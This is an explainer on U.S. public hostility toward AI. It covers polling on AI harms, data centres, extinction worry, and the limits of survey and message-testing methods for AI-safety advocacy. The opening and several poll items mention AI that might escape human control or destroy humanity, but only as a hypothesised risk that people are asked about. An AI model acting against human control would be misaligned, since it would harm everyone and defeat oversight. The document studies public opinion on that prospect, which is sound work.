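# Public hostility toward AI and the problem of introducing AI risk to people who do not seek it out

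## Why is it hard to tell people who dislike AI about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human control. Extinction risk is the possibility that such a catastrophe wipes out humanity. The usual argument for taking AI risk seriously is that nobody can yet reliably check what aims an AI system has learned, because developers train it on huge amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. If people stood in the way of such a system's aims, they might notice too late to stop it.

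Present harms are those that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, higher power bills and loss of privacy. A household can check its power bill, but nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI more capable than any human, so a listener has to rely on an argument for that risk or on the person making it.

Hostility toward AI, meaning a negative overall judgement of AI or its makers for any reason, has become common in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more American adults expect AI to have a bad effect on them and on society than expect a good one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this hostility as an opportunity for AI safety advocates, the people who work or campaign to reduce AI risk, but noted that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Someone can dislike AI because of its makers,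 its cost or its effect on their daughter's homework, and have no opinion on what AI will be able to do in ten years.

Distrust of companies can make people less likely to believe warnings about AI risk. *Conditional Values* (2026) reviews research by Schepman and Rodway, who found that negative attitudes to AI went together with distrust of corporations. Someone with both attitudes has reason to oppose AI firms, but just as much reason to disbelieve the heads of those firms when they sign a statement about extinction.

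### Useless or powerful

People who dislike AI also disagree about whether it works. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He was describing commentators and researchers, but the same division exists among people who never write about AI. Two invented cases show how it affects people's responses to a warning about AI risk.

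Ruth and Owen would both tell a pollster that AI is bad for the world, but for different reasons. Ruth is a paralegal whose firm bought an AI research tool that cites nonexistent court cases. She spends her afternoons checking its work and considers the product a swindle. Owen illustrates book covers. His publishers now use AI to generate most of their covers, each in a minute, and he cannot say that the results look worse than his.

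A speaker tells Ruth and Owen that companies are building AI that may be impossible to control and could kill everyone. To Ruth this sounds like more of the sales pitch, because the program she knows cannot get a citation right and the people who say AI could end the human race want her firm's money. Owen readily believes that AI will get stronger, since it has already beaten him. But he has rent due, and to him the speaker seems to have changed the subject.

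Others have defended Ruth's view in print. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer attacks the AI industry and also dismisses extinction warnings. He argues that language models predict plausible text whether or not it is true, so they will always make errors. He concludes that such unreliable systems will not replace workers en masse, which makes the fear of mass job loss as speculative as the fear of extinction. In his view, politicians who repeat either fear are accepting the industry's own story about how powerful its products are, and warnings about superhuman AI therefore help the companies.

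Dan Kagan-Kans describes the same outlook on the American left in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer. He finds two beliefs that support each other. One is that AI is merely autocomplete, and the other is that AI is a con, which would explain why autocomplete attracts so much money. He also quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says newcomers grow suspicious when executives announce that their technology might destroy the world and then build it, because the executives must either be psychopaths or not believe what they say.

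Ruth's view of the technology is out of date. The research group METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Bregman cites a rise from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in 2026, and he likens dismissing AI to climate denial. That comparison is unlikely to persuade Ruth, because she judges AI by the tool she uses.

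Common ideas about how chatbots work probably make warnings about AI risk even harder to believe. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a poll in which 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought that it follows a prewritten script. Only 28% knew that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. Someone who thinks a chatbot is looking up answers in a database can imagine it being wrong or out of date, but will find it hard to imagine it escaping human control.

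Newton's split drew objections from the people he was classifying. Marcus's *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* calls it a false dichotomy because sceptics tend to document AI's risks as well as its failures. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* argues that AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised, a position that fits neither camp. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) reports that the writer Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of sceptics.

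Karpf's point affects how to interpret surveys. Ruth may well agree that AI is dangerous and mean that it makes things up. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Civiqs asked Americans to explain in their own words how AI is unsafe. The most common main concern was mistakes and false output, at 21%, while 8% were mainly concerned about AI becoming autonomous.

Two categories are too few, but people do seem to divide over how capable AI is or will become. Even among AI experts, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is too far away to be worth worrying about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that this answer correlated highly with their other beliefs. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted the American public into four classes. The most alarmed class gave AI drivers middling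 ratings, while a less worried class that also distrusted AI was more sceptical of its driving. A low opinion of AI's abilities and a strong fear of AI are evidently separate, and an average over all four classes would hide that.

### People who came to listen and people who did not

Advocates get most of their face-to-face experience with opt-in audiences, people who chose to hear about AI risk, such as readers of a book on it or visitors to a talk. That experience can mislead them about incidental audiences, who come across the subject without looking for it, in an advertising break or in a video that an app plays next.

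In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience taken at the start and end. Of fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.

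These polls are weak evidence that the argument wins over newcomers, because the audience was already worried before Soares spoke. The median respondent began by putting the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 40–60%, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median of 5%. Only one of the 89 people who completed both polls had heard nothing about the arguments before. Starting estimates did not vary significantly with how much people had heard, so newcomers also started out worried.

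Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the attendees selected themselves, and that people who have just sat through such a talk may feel pressure to report more worry. Soares was both speaker and co-author, and the study had no comparison group that heard something else. The result supports only the modest claim that curious people who already take the danger seriously, and who have an hour to spare, can become more worried after such a talk. Ruth would not have come, though Owen might have if the talk had been about illustrators.

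### From private persuasion to public campaigns

For years AI safety advocates hardly needed to think about Ruth or Owen, because they were playing what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", trying to persuade researchers, executives and officials behind the scenes. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one reason they were discreet is that they feared publicity would set off a race to build the technology that worried them. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

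Efforts to warn the public about AI risk became visible in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

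Both documents received heavy press coverage, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after they came out.

Advocates kept trying to reach the public anyway, partly because technical research and direct appeals to policymakers had made too little progress. MIRI had spent most of its 24 years researching how to build very capable AI safely. It concluded that this research was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster, and began shifting towards communications and policy work in 2023. The 2025 book was part of the same effort. PauseAI, a campaign group that started in 2023, describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act on it without public support.

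In 2026, AI risk campaigns began to reach people who had not sought them out. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reported in February on the Future of Life Institute's $8 million American advertising campaign of the same name. One advertisement is about whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. The institute called the campaign "pro-human" and emphasized lost jobs and AI's influence on young minds. Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded in January, wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. In September, an Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

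### What the instruments measure

Campaigners who address strangers have four main methods for predicting what will work, but people often draw stronger conclusions from the results than the methods can support.

A CBS News poll found that most Americans doubt that their government will ensure the appropriate use of AI. The margin of error usually reported with such a result accounts for chance differences between the sample and the country, but not for the effect of wording, which can matter more. For the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), pollsters showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements and asked which they preferred, and voters overwhelmingly chose the "pro-human" future. Whoever writes both statements in such a pair also decides how attractive the rejected one sounds.

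Polls can also mislead about salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% express concern about losing control of AI. Yet in their own survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. In the Civiqs poll, only 8% of Americans named autonomous AI as their main worry. The 60% and 8% figures come from different populations, and Civiqs counted only each person's strongest concern, but much of the gap probably arises because people can agree that something is worrying without thinking of it unprompted.

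In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts, such as a warning about extinction and a piece about gardening, then compare the groups' answers. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the text. The Harvard study lacked this comparison. The method cannot show whether anyone would have read the warning outside the survey, and it shows whether the effect lasts only if researchers survey the same people again weeks later. Survey panellists represent an incidental audience better than lecture-goers do because they did not sign up to hear about AI, but they are paid to read to the end.

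In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested eighteen messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes included jobs, children and existential risk. The study used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), which ranks messages against one another. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person therefore saw each message a little over three times on average. The method's strength is that it forces a choice, because people who rate messages one by one tend to give everything high marks.

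Existential risk ranked last when respondents picked the most and least compelling messages, which means they found the other themes more compelling. The test measures only relative appeal, because every question produces one "most" and one "least" pick even if all the messages are strong or all are weak. It would take a survey experiment to find out whether an extinction message would persuade someone who read it on its own. A high rank doesn't guarantee action either. Jobs ranked first, but people in the accompanying focus groups rarely connected that worry with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

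In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The organiser averages the dial positions throughout the script to find the exact phrases where approval drops. This is more useful than a ranking for someone rewriting an advertisement. But a few dozen people can't represent a whole country, and their ratings depend on the speaker's voice as well as the words. The test also measures approval rather than belief. Someone who dislikes AI might turn the dial up at every insult to an AI company without noticing that the script mentioned extinction.

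## How hostile is the public to AI, and about what?

Americans who dislike AI clearly outnumber those who like it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each, though the margins varied a lot. Much of that variation depends on whether the pollster offers a middle answer.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. A few days later, NBC News (2026) asked registered voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks or its risks outweigh its benefits. The question offered no middle answer, and 57% said the risks were greater.

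Other large polls follow the same pattern, with a smaller negative share when the question offers a middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) both report a negative share of 39% on questions with a middle answer. On questions without one, the negative share was 55% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and 57% in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

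| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Middle answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | AI's effect on society over 20 years | Yes | 40% | 16% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits or its risks outweigh the other? | No | 57% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | No | 55% | 34% |
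| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | AI's effect on the US over 10 years | Yes | 39% | 18% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | Yearly survey | US adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | Yes | 39% | 9% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | No | 57% | 42% |

Around 40% of Americans seem to have made up their minds against AI. The 57% in the headlines also includes people who would have said "both" if given the option. Undecided people don't all lean the same way. The negative share is 17 points higher in ABC's poll than in Pew's, but the positive share is 26 points higher. The polls were taken eight months apart and worded differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how undecided people lean.

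Worry is more common than hostility. In the newest Pew figures that Roser cites, 52% are more concerned than excited about AI and 9% are more excited than concerned. But when Quinnipiac University asked about the two feelings separately, 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% of Americans are both.

### Is hostility growing?

Pew's polling suggests that public concern about AI has grown over several years. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. It has since risen to 52%. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

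The yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup complicates this. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On this measure, the public as a whole is about as negative as it was in the first year after ChatGPT came out.

Young adults are the exception: among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They make up roughly a fifth of adults, so if the total has not moved, older Americans must on average be a few points less negative than in 2023. Americans in general have turned against AI over the past year, but over the full three years it is mainly the young who have.

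Quinnipiac University recorded the sharpest recent change, with the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rising from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so some of the rise probably came from people forming a view for the first time.

Opinion may have levelled off since then. The Annenberg surveys of spring and summer 2026 interviewed mostly the same people twice, and the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported 64% in October, after a month of prominent extinction warnings.

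### More use, less liking

AI use has grown quickly over the same period. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of their question changed slightly. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in eleven months, while the share who expected AI to do harm rose by 11 points.

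Public dislike of AI does not seem to come from using it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who dislike it may avoid it, but this kind of survey cannot show which.

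Both things can be true, because a trend across a country is separate from a difference between its people. A lot of AI use is also not very voluntary. Ruth, who has to check her firm's AI tool, would count as a heavy user in any of these polls. Six in ten Americans told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asked for them.

Some willing users have also become less enthusiastic about AI. Alberto cites a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, published in April 2026, in which excitement about AI among daily users fell by 18 points in a year. Reluctant people becoming daily users is unlikely to account for much of the fall, because young people's overall use barely changed that year.

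### AI's effect on society and on oneself

People judge AI's effect on their own lives more favorably than its effect on society. In the Pew survey, 31% expected AI to affect them negatively, while 40% expected it to affect society negatively. ABC News found that 57% called AI bad for society, but people were evenly split on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

A University of Wisconsin survey shows that the gap comes from people expecting AI to harm them less than it harms others, while expecting about the same benefit. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to rate AI's risks and benefits on five-point scales for society, for the average American and for themselves. The share choosing one of the top two risk ratings was 49% for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves.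 For benefits, the shares were 25.5%, 23% and 25%.

People also see AI as more of a threat to other people's jobs than to their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. That was up from 21% a year earlier, so more workers now worry about their own jobs. Extinction would affect everyone, but a listener who is used to thinking of AI's harms as other people's may think of extinction the same way.

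### Who dislikes AI most

**Age.** Young people are the most negative about AI's effect on society. In the ABC News poll, 65% of adults under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show a wider gap, with 47% of under-30s and 30% of over-65s expecting harm to the country. Annenberg's finding about use would suggest the opposite, since under-30s use AI more than over-65s do. Concern about jobs is a likely reason. Gallup found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. The generations hardly differ on Quinnipiac's question about daily life, though, with 55% of Gen Z and 58% of baby boomers expecting more harm than good.

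Women are more negative about AI than men. In a Quinnipiac poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. NBC asked voters how they felt about AI, and Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports net ratings (the positive share minus the negative share) of minus 41 among women aged 18 to 49 and plus 2 among men over 50.

**Income and education.** Quinnipiac found that 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected harm from AI in daily life, compared with 55% in each of the two middle income groups and 41% in households earning over $200,000. Only in the highest income group did more people expect good than harm. Education matters less consistently. One of NBC's pollsters said that negativity drops as education rises (The Greek Courier, 2026). But when Eom and colleagues asked about risk to society, 48% of people with a four-year degree rated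 it high, the same share as among those who had not gone past high school.

A gap between the parties seems to be opening. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Democrats and Republicans rated AI's risk to society almost identically. A year later, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told ABC's pollsters that AI is bad for society. Those surveys asked different questions, but Pew has asked the same one twice. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly; by 2026 the figures were 65% and 53%. The overall figure stayed at 59% even though the parties moved in opposite directions. President Trump's support for the industry is the obvious possible cause. The gap is modest by American standards, though, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September people's views did not closely follow either party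 or age.

### What people object to

The October poll by ABC News asked about five possible consequences of AI's growth. The shares of Americans who saw a high risk of each were:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Extinction ranks last, but a third of Americans still rated it "high risk", which is a strong answer to give about the end of humanity. 40% of Democrats gave that answer, compared with 24% of Republicans.

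Only a minority of people saw a big chance of AI delivering the benefits the industry has promised for years: 34% for making everyday tasks easier, 20% for making people more productive and 13% for creating many new jobs.

Annenberg's surveys covered thirteen areas of life and subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. Privacy and data security scored lowest at minus 63, followed by children's safety online at minus 50 and jobs at minus 46. Medical research, at plus 41, was the only area with a positive score. A person can consistently expect AI to cure diseases and to endanger their children online, and "anti-AI" describes that person poorly. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar order from a Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters thought that AI hurts privacy and 56% that it hurts job creation.

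All these figures depend on a pollster naming the harm first. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI, 14% called it innovative or helpful and another 14% called it a bad idea. Only 5% mentioned jobs, and 1% stopping data centres. The share who called AI dangerous or said they were afraid of it had fallen from 16% in 2023 to 10%.

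AI ranked low among people's worries in the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, for which the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in 2025. The ranking may understate the concern a little. A father who fears that software will take his job, or that a chatbot will harm his son, could reasonably count those fears as worries about unemployment and mental health, which both ranked higher. But the ranking does suggest that few people think of AI as a problem in its own right.

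### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, has grown faster than any other form of hostility. Alberto cites Change Research polls in which support for building them locally fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 26% to 65%. He also cites a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area, making them less welcome than nuclear plants.

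The best evidence that individuals changed their minds about local data centres comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed the same people in spring and summer. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% overall, and it rose more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats. The same respondents' views of AI's effect on the country remained stable, so people can evidently turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI. Heavy users of AI were about as opposed to local data centres as non-users, at 60% and 64%.

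Cost is a major reason people oppose data centres. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, choosing from a list of three reasons. In an earlier Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a local data centre and 28% opposed one, but support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill.

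Concern about AI's environmental impact has also grown, mostly among Democrats. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that 53% of Americans are highly concerned, up from 41% a year earlier, and that only about three in ten are as concerned about air travel or meat production.

In the ABC News poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community, and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the United States. The second figure would be far lower if people objected only to living next to something large and noisy.

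### Is AI part of a wider grievance?

One interpretation, sometimes called AI populism, is that these objections are part of an older grievance against institutions and the rich. People with this grievance argue that billionaires own the technology while everyone else pays for it through lower wages and higher power bills, so they would resent AI even if it worked perfectly.

Hostility toward AI can draw on widespread grievances about wealth and power. In an NBC News poll, 84% of voters agreed that the very rich and powerful are above the law and look out for each other, and 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems are stacked against people like them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 5% of adults said the people leading AI's development represent their interests. In a survey of over 1,400 Californians by the advocacy group TechEquity, cited in Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far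 More Scared of AI Than Excited*, 59% thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Fox News found voters twice as likely to expect AI to increase income inequality as to reduce it.

People with higher incomes are less likely to expect AI to harm their daily lives, but they distrust the people in charge of it about as much as poorer people do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of adults in the lowest income group and 48% in the highest felt that AI's leaders do not represent them. ABC found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality. This distrust therefore does not seem to be a grievance of the poor against the rich.

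The difference in attitudes between income groups may have more to do with use of AI than with resentment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 62% of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in those earning under $50,000. After accounting for income, Annenberg still found that heavy users were less negative about AI. People whose employers pay for good AI tools, and who know how to use them, are likely to think better of AI than people who encounter it mainly as a customer-service bot.

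The timing is harder to explain by grievance. In NBC's polling, 59% said the system is "stacked against people like me", but so did 57% in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 59% in April 1992. A feeling that has changed so little since 2022 can explain why many people were ready to think badly of AI, but not why they came to expect more harm from it between 2025 and 2026. Distrust of AI companies has not risen sharply either. Pew's figure is the same as in 2024, and Gallup found slightly more trust in businesses' use of AI in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, despite a fall in the last year. The theory fits young adults best, since the share of under-30s with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in that year, while their hostility rose.

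Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of AI increasing inequality (66% compared with 36%). Yet 58% of Republicans oppose a data centre in their community, so some of them must have other reasons, and power bills are an obvious candidate.

Supporting the theory requires evidence that the same people hold both attitudes. NBC asked the same voters about the system and about AI, but its published totals do not show how far the answers overlapped. Schepman and Rodway's research does provide such evidence, but only for the claim that people who distrust companies tend to dislike AI, which is narrower than the populist claim.

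### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the people most hostile to AI. In a survey of 25 countries that Pew Research Center published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries. Alberto takes it as widely understood that Americans are turning against AI more than people in any other country, but the share was also about half in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

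South Korea was at the other end, with 16% more concerned than excited. Campaigners there could not count on the hostility that American campaigners find. The rest of the world is not especially keen on AI either. The median share of people more excited than concerned was also only 16%, and the most common answer was equal concern and excitement.

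## How much did the public worry about AI extinction before September 2026?

Before extinction warnings became front-page news in September 2026, few people gave much thought to the idea that AI might destroy humanity, though many would agree with it if a pollster raised it.

In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which came last of the five specific threats, behind pandemics at 8%. Yet 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought the same about the next 10 years.

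In the same survey, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that even people who believe humanity might end find lost jobs easier to imagine.

Some respondents may have kept quiet about extinction for fear of sounding unhinged. People often attribute to others a view they are shy of admitting, so the researchers also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, close to the 9% who said they held the view themselves, so probably few respondents hid it out of embarrassment.

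### Half of Americans say AI will probably destroy humanity

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", including that AI will destroy humanity. In total, 53% called this very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (34%). The two figures don't add up to 53% because of rounding.

The rest of the questionnaire gives reasons to doubt that half the country had reached a firm conclusion. On the two preceding questions, 17% of respondents said they were not sure about AI's effect on their own lives, and 13% said the same about its effect on humanity. On the predictions, the likely and unlikely answers add up to 100%, so undecided people either had to choose one or were left out of the figures.

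Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have said both. An AI could perhaps escape control without being smarter than people, but it seems more plausible that many respondents chose "somewhat likely" for anything they could imagine. More people expected AI to destroy humanity (53%) than expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative (47%). The 20% who thought it "very likely" that AI would destroy humanity are a safer estimate of how many Americans seriously expected that outcome.

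British answers varied just as much with the question. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Four months earlier, YouGov had asked people in nine Western countries, including Britain, to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9–16% chose robots or AI, and 53–65% chose nuclear war. A "threat to humanity" can mean much less than extinction, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 75% and at most 16%.

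It is hard to say whether the fear was growing. In the nearest American comparison, an April 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities, 44% of respondents said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, again with no time limit. The 53% in 2025 may therefore reflect a modest rise. YouGov also found that, after March 2025, Americans grew more concerned about AI ending the human race.

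In Britain, worry about AI extinction seems to have risen by 2023 and then stopped rising. According to YouGov (2023), the share choosing AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction was 5% in 2016, 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement. No country in the August 2025 survey exceeded 16%, so the British figure had not risen further despite two more years of rapid progress in AI.

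### Believing it without making it a priority

The clearest evidence that people can believe AI will probably cause human extinction without making AI a top issue comes from a poll that asked the same people about both. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

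Voters who expected extinction but did not choose AI as one of their top two issues may still have cared a good deal about it. Someone with a sick parent, for example, might have chosen healthcare and prices. But the figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly a third of everyone who put AI there, so most of them must have had other reasons.

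Jain's 27% is also half the Yahoo/YouGov figure, although both questions were about likelihood. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, and a respondent might take "destroy humanity" to include a collapse of civilisation that some people survive. The polls differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

Extinction ranks low even among people's worries about technology. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% on privacy.

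AI in general may have been moving up people's lists of concerns by then. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. This is hard to reconcile with AI's low rank in the Seismic Foundation's survey a year earlier, though Public First covered ten more countries and asked about the next five years. The result covers every worry about AI, including jobs, so it is weak evidence of how many people worried about extinction.

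### How the question shapes the answer

In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and 26% disagreed. Agreeing with a statement like that takes the least effort, because people can do it the first time they hear it and don't have to give anything up.

Questions about concern produce even higher figures, partly because "concerned" can mean several things. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents might be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million can truthfully say they are concerned about it. Many other threats score highly for the same reason. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

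The answer scale matters too. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about that prospect. But people who knew of the issue could choose only among three degrees of concern and "not at all concerned", so those who were only slightly worried had to be counted as somewhat concerned.

Asking people how likely they think extinction is removes some of this ambiguity, but their answers depend heavily on the time limit. In April 2023, the share of Americans who thought human extinction from AI was at least moderately likely more than doubled when Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years instead of the next ten. When YouGov asked with no time limit, the share was double the 50-year figure, though YouGov used a different scale.

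When people can choose only a few threats from a list, the share who choose AI depends partly on the other options. In the American part of YouGov's August 2025 survey, 16% chose AI as one of their three threats, putting it behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% versus 12%), but that does not necessarily mean they feared it more, because 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans.

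The most demanding surveys ask people to name extinction risks without giving them a list. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Nine percent mentioned AI, about half the share that chose it from a list in YouGov's 2023 survey (17%). Climate change rose from 38% with the list to 58% without one, probably because people writing their own answers nearly always gave three. AI's share fell even though people gave more answers. People may not think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but worry that naming it will look silly.

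Gallup (2026) also uses an open-ended question, asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. As usual, the leading answers in February 2026 were government, immigration and the economy.

| What respondents did | Survey | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their concern about a threat to humanity | YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | 75% concerned |
| Rated their concern about AI dominating humans | Verasight, US, July–August 2025 | 69% concerned |
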